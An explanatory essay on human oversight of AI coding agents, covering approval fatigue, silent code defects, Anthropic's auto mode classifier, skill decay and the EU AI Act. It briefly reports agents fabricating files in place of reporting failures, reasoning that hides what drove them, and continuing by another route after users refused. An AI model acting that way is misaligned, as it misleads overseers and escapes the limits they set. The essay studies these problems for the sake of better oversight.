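Companies that sell AI agents already hold much of the data that other industries lack, because their software can log every action an agent takes and every approval a person gives. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of the loop as planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools, and observing the result. Much of the research on supervising agents concerns programmers, whose agents edit files, install software and run commands.

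### How the job differs from supervising a plant

The person who supervises an agent is usually also its user and wants the work finished. Questioning a request instead of approving it delays that work.

Agents also act faster than people can read. If an agent takes 200 actions in an hour and a supervisor needs 20 seconds to judge each one, checking them all would take about 67 minutes, so the supervisor would fall behind even with a single agent. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, according to AFP, far more than one person could have followed step by step.

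An agent's account of its own work can be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' written reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and in which agents fabricated files instead of reporting a failure. A supervisor who reads only the agent's report is in much the same position as the Three Mile Island operators who trusted the relief valve's panel light.

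There may also be no physical balance to check the work against. Software comes closest to having one, because programmers can run tests and errors often surface quickly. Reid and colleagues contrast software with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the work, and long-range planning, where nobody can check whether a plan was the best one. But developers can also rely too much on tests. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both, just as an inflow calculated from a faulty gauge agrees with that gauge.

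In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that Bainbridge's warnings still hold and adds five ironies specific to AI. People have trouble understanding AI and adapting to it. They cannot easily see its limitations and biases, which can bias their own decisions, and they struggle to judge how reliable it is. The fifth irony is that AI was not intelligent enough for many of its intended uses. Agents have become much more capable since 2023, so this last point is weaker now. The other four may have become more serious, because a supervisor who sees fewer errors has fewer chances to learn what kinds of errors the agent makes.

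The supervisor of an agent is better off than a pilot in one respect. Stopping an agent is usually harmless, and programmers keep old versions of their files, so they can undo many mistakes. They may not be able to undo a deleted database or a leaked password.

### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the agent's maker, Anthropic, describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

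Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. "Auto mode", a classifier that approves or blocks actions without asking the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

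The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. People who approve without reading also get through more prompts, which may explain some of the decline. Anthropic was using the results to justify making auto mode the default. It did not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this test, which is half of the comparison in Sheridan and Parasuraman's method. Even so, the testers were a poor safeguard, since they missed six out of seven obviously dangerous commands.

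The testers would also have added little as a second check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because an attentive person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns vendors not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Refusing can be frustrating. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another route, and could not tell whether it was still within the limit set by those refusals.

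Many approval prompts also give people too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

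In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, because finished code does not show that the agent read a password or deleted a file along the way. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved without close review more often than those who did not, so awareness of the risk is evidently not enough to prevent this. These are self-reports from volunteers, who may differ from developers in general.

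### Errors that look like success

Supervisors must judge the finished work as well as individual actions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the provided checks in two, and passed the checks despite a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

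In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could find this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero. Running the supplied example again would not show the error.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 65 cases they did more than run the required checks, so they seldom failed for lack of activity. But in 23 cases they took only generic steps, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

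Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught and fixed a defect. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed a defect or failed to fix it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, though they presumably spent part of the extra time on the repair.

Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. These results support keeping supervisors skilled in the underlying work, although only seven participants were advanced programmers.

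A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The effect of feedback may last longer. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had performed, and they then resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice could also explain some of this gain.

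Real supervisors have less reason to be suspicious than these participants, who found a defect in four of six tasks. They may also have more at stake. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and did not seem worth more effort.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these lapses will get worse with time. They apply Bainbridge's argument to agents, saying that people who hand over their work gradually lose the attention, critical judgement and knowledge they need to oversee it.

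They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approvals. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next supervisor's job harder. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

The argument combines fatigue, which sets in quickly, with a gradual loss of ability. The decline within Anthropic's sessions is evidence of fatigue. Evidence for the loss of ability comes mostly from elsewhere, such as from pilots and endoscopists who did worse at some tasks after working with automation. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance affected how well people learned a programming library, and the effect depended on how they used the assistance. Supervising agents for years plausibly erodes programming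 skill, but a long-term study of supervisors would be much stronger evidence.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share responsibility for the remedy. Developers can have users record their own view before seeing the agent's, ask them at important moments what would change their mind, and group related actions so that people can judge them together. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff, require some work without AI, and stop rewarding sheer volume of output. Mitchell and colleagues also want the reviewer to be someone who does not benefit from approving the work, which is difficult when the reviewer is the user.

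They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while a long plan unfolds. This shows that adaptation is harder, but people may already be adapting. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to have moved from answering prompts to watching for problems.

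Others think better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong, can settle a reader's opinion too early, and do nothing about long sessions. Anthropic's classifier suggests that tools can help a great deal against obviously dangerous commands. Tools will probably help less when the agent has misunderstood the user, because they may have no better record of what the user wanted than the agent does.

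A more radical objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have made AI systems reliably do what people intend. Nobody has yet shown that this can be done, and training on people's preferences cannot guarantee it, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less critical. This is a good reason to keep overseers for now, but it does not show that human approval is the best form of oversight.

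### Five ways to organise the checking

An employer can choose between several arrangements, most of which have a close relative in older industries.

| Arrangement | Closest earlier proposal | Evidence with agents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Patriot crews approving each launch | Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands | Constant interruption |
| Review selected steps | Driverless cars that ask for advice | Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands | Nobody sees what the filter lets through |
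| Insert known errors | False weapons in baggage scans | Detection rose after feedback in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues | Time spent on false problems, and surveillance |
| Rotate reviewers | Returning tasks to operators at intervals | Indirect: Anthropic's testers did worse later in a session | Extra staff and handovers |
| Keep some work unaided | Scheduled manual flying | Indirect: skilled programmers caught more silent defects | Slower work and more human error |

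Approving every step is sensible only if there are few steps and the prompt explains each one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most permission prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, while the most informative displays are for file changes and whole plans. Reviewing plans is a reasonable alternative. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. But the agent may depart from the plan, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tended to treat it as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

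If people review only selected steps, something has to select them. Auto mode tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In real sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate test, auto mode's classifier still missed 7% of attacks designed to defeat it after improvements, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An employer with many agents must also plan for a surge of requests, which Waymo had not done before the San Francisco power cut.

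Reviewing only selected steps is safer when the other steps can do little damage. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the answers developers wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Each of these reduces the harm from a missed error, which matters more as supervisors review fewer steps.

Planting known errors in a supervisor's work can both measure attention and improve it. An employer can do this safely by changing only the text of a prompt, as in Anthropic's experiment, where approving the altered prompt never ran anything dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking well. The results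 are also too imprecise to rank individuals. A supervisor who catches 5 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

Rotating reviewers addresses fatigue, but even if it kept every reviewer as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in a session, they would still catch only about 17% of dangerous commands. Each new reviewer also has to learn what the agent has done so far, so rotation suits a series of short, separate tasks better than one long task.

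### How much unaided skill to keep

Gan and Gan offer a way to decide how much unaided work is enough. They define "verification capacity" as people's ability to detect a specified error without the usual automated checker. An organisation first chooses the error it must catch, then works out what evidence would remain if the checker failed. Finally, it asks whether its people would stay skilled enough until the checker returned or new training took effect.

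Promising to retrain people after a failure is not enough. Suppose a company needs a skill level of 1, its staff lose 10% of their skill each month, and new training first helps after four months. Staff who start at 1 will have fallen to 0.73 by the fourth monthly decision. To stay at 1 or above throughout, they must start at:

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37

Gan and Gan would measure skill by planting known errors among work that is otherwise correct, then testing people with and without the checker. The test must count false alarms, because someone who rejects everything will find every error. Their score is the d′ measure of telling real events from noise:

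d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good work rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of good work scores about 1.6, while someone who catches 90% at the same false-alarm rate scores about 2.9. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures this score with a standard error of about 0.25, which is too imprecise to reveal one month's decline.

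They suggest a rule for employers that copies the three parts of the American reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls short. The minimum would be based on the detection target rather than a fixed number of hours.

The monthly loss in the example is invented, and each organisation would have to measure its own. Many may need less human skill than the calculation implies. Gan and Gan accept that a company can hold back more work for review during an outage, or suspend the work altogether. In their model, letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6% in the organisation that had stopped practising. A software team that can pause its agents until the checker returns needs little human skill in reserve for outages, but pausing does not help if the checker fails silently.

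### Oversight as a job

Someone also has to want to do this work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 12 people who had experience grading students. In groups of three, the participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, which left them less than 15 seconds per answer.

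Most graders began by regrading every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some felt bored or useless. One looked for answers with undeserved full marks, and felt bad because every correction lowered a student's grade. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and had a better experience.

Participants wanted a clear role, some understanding of how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people. They designed screens to match. Two groups left out the accept-or-reject choice for each test because it led people to grade everything again. Others sorted answers by the AI's confidence, so that people could start where it was least certain. That would save time, but it would leave errors the AI was confident about until last.

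The workshops suggest that an employer should tell supervisors which part of the work to check and why. Without that guidance, supervisors may redo everything if they are conscientious or approve everything if they are tired. However, the workshops did not measure whether any of these designs helped people catch more errors, and grading is simpler than supervising an agent.

### What Article 14 requires

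Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

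*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) examines Article 14 of the EU AI Act and proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The person must be able to change what the system does, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. A permission prompt meets the first condition. However, an opaque command undermines the person's knowledge of the situation, a long session can undermine their control of their own actions, and a deadline can undermine their intention to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, much like Elish's moral crumple zone.

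Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight from "systemic" oversight, in which someone studies the system's results over days or weeks and then changes the system or the way people use it. Systemic oversight fits agents well, because a reviewer can read a sample of logs at a sensible pace. It cannot stop irreversible actions, so an employer still needs to limit them or require approval for them.

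A 2026 amendment delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk merely because it acts by itself, so most of the developers in these studies probably fall outside Article 14. The article will generally apply to an employer whose agent screens job applicants, and that employer could use the time before December 2027 to plant known errors and count how many its reviewers catch.
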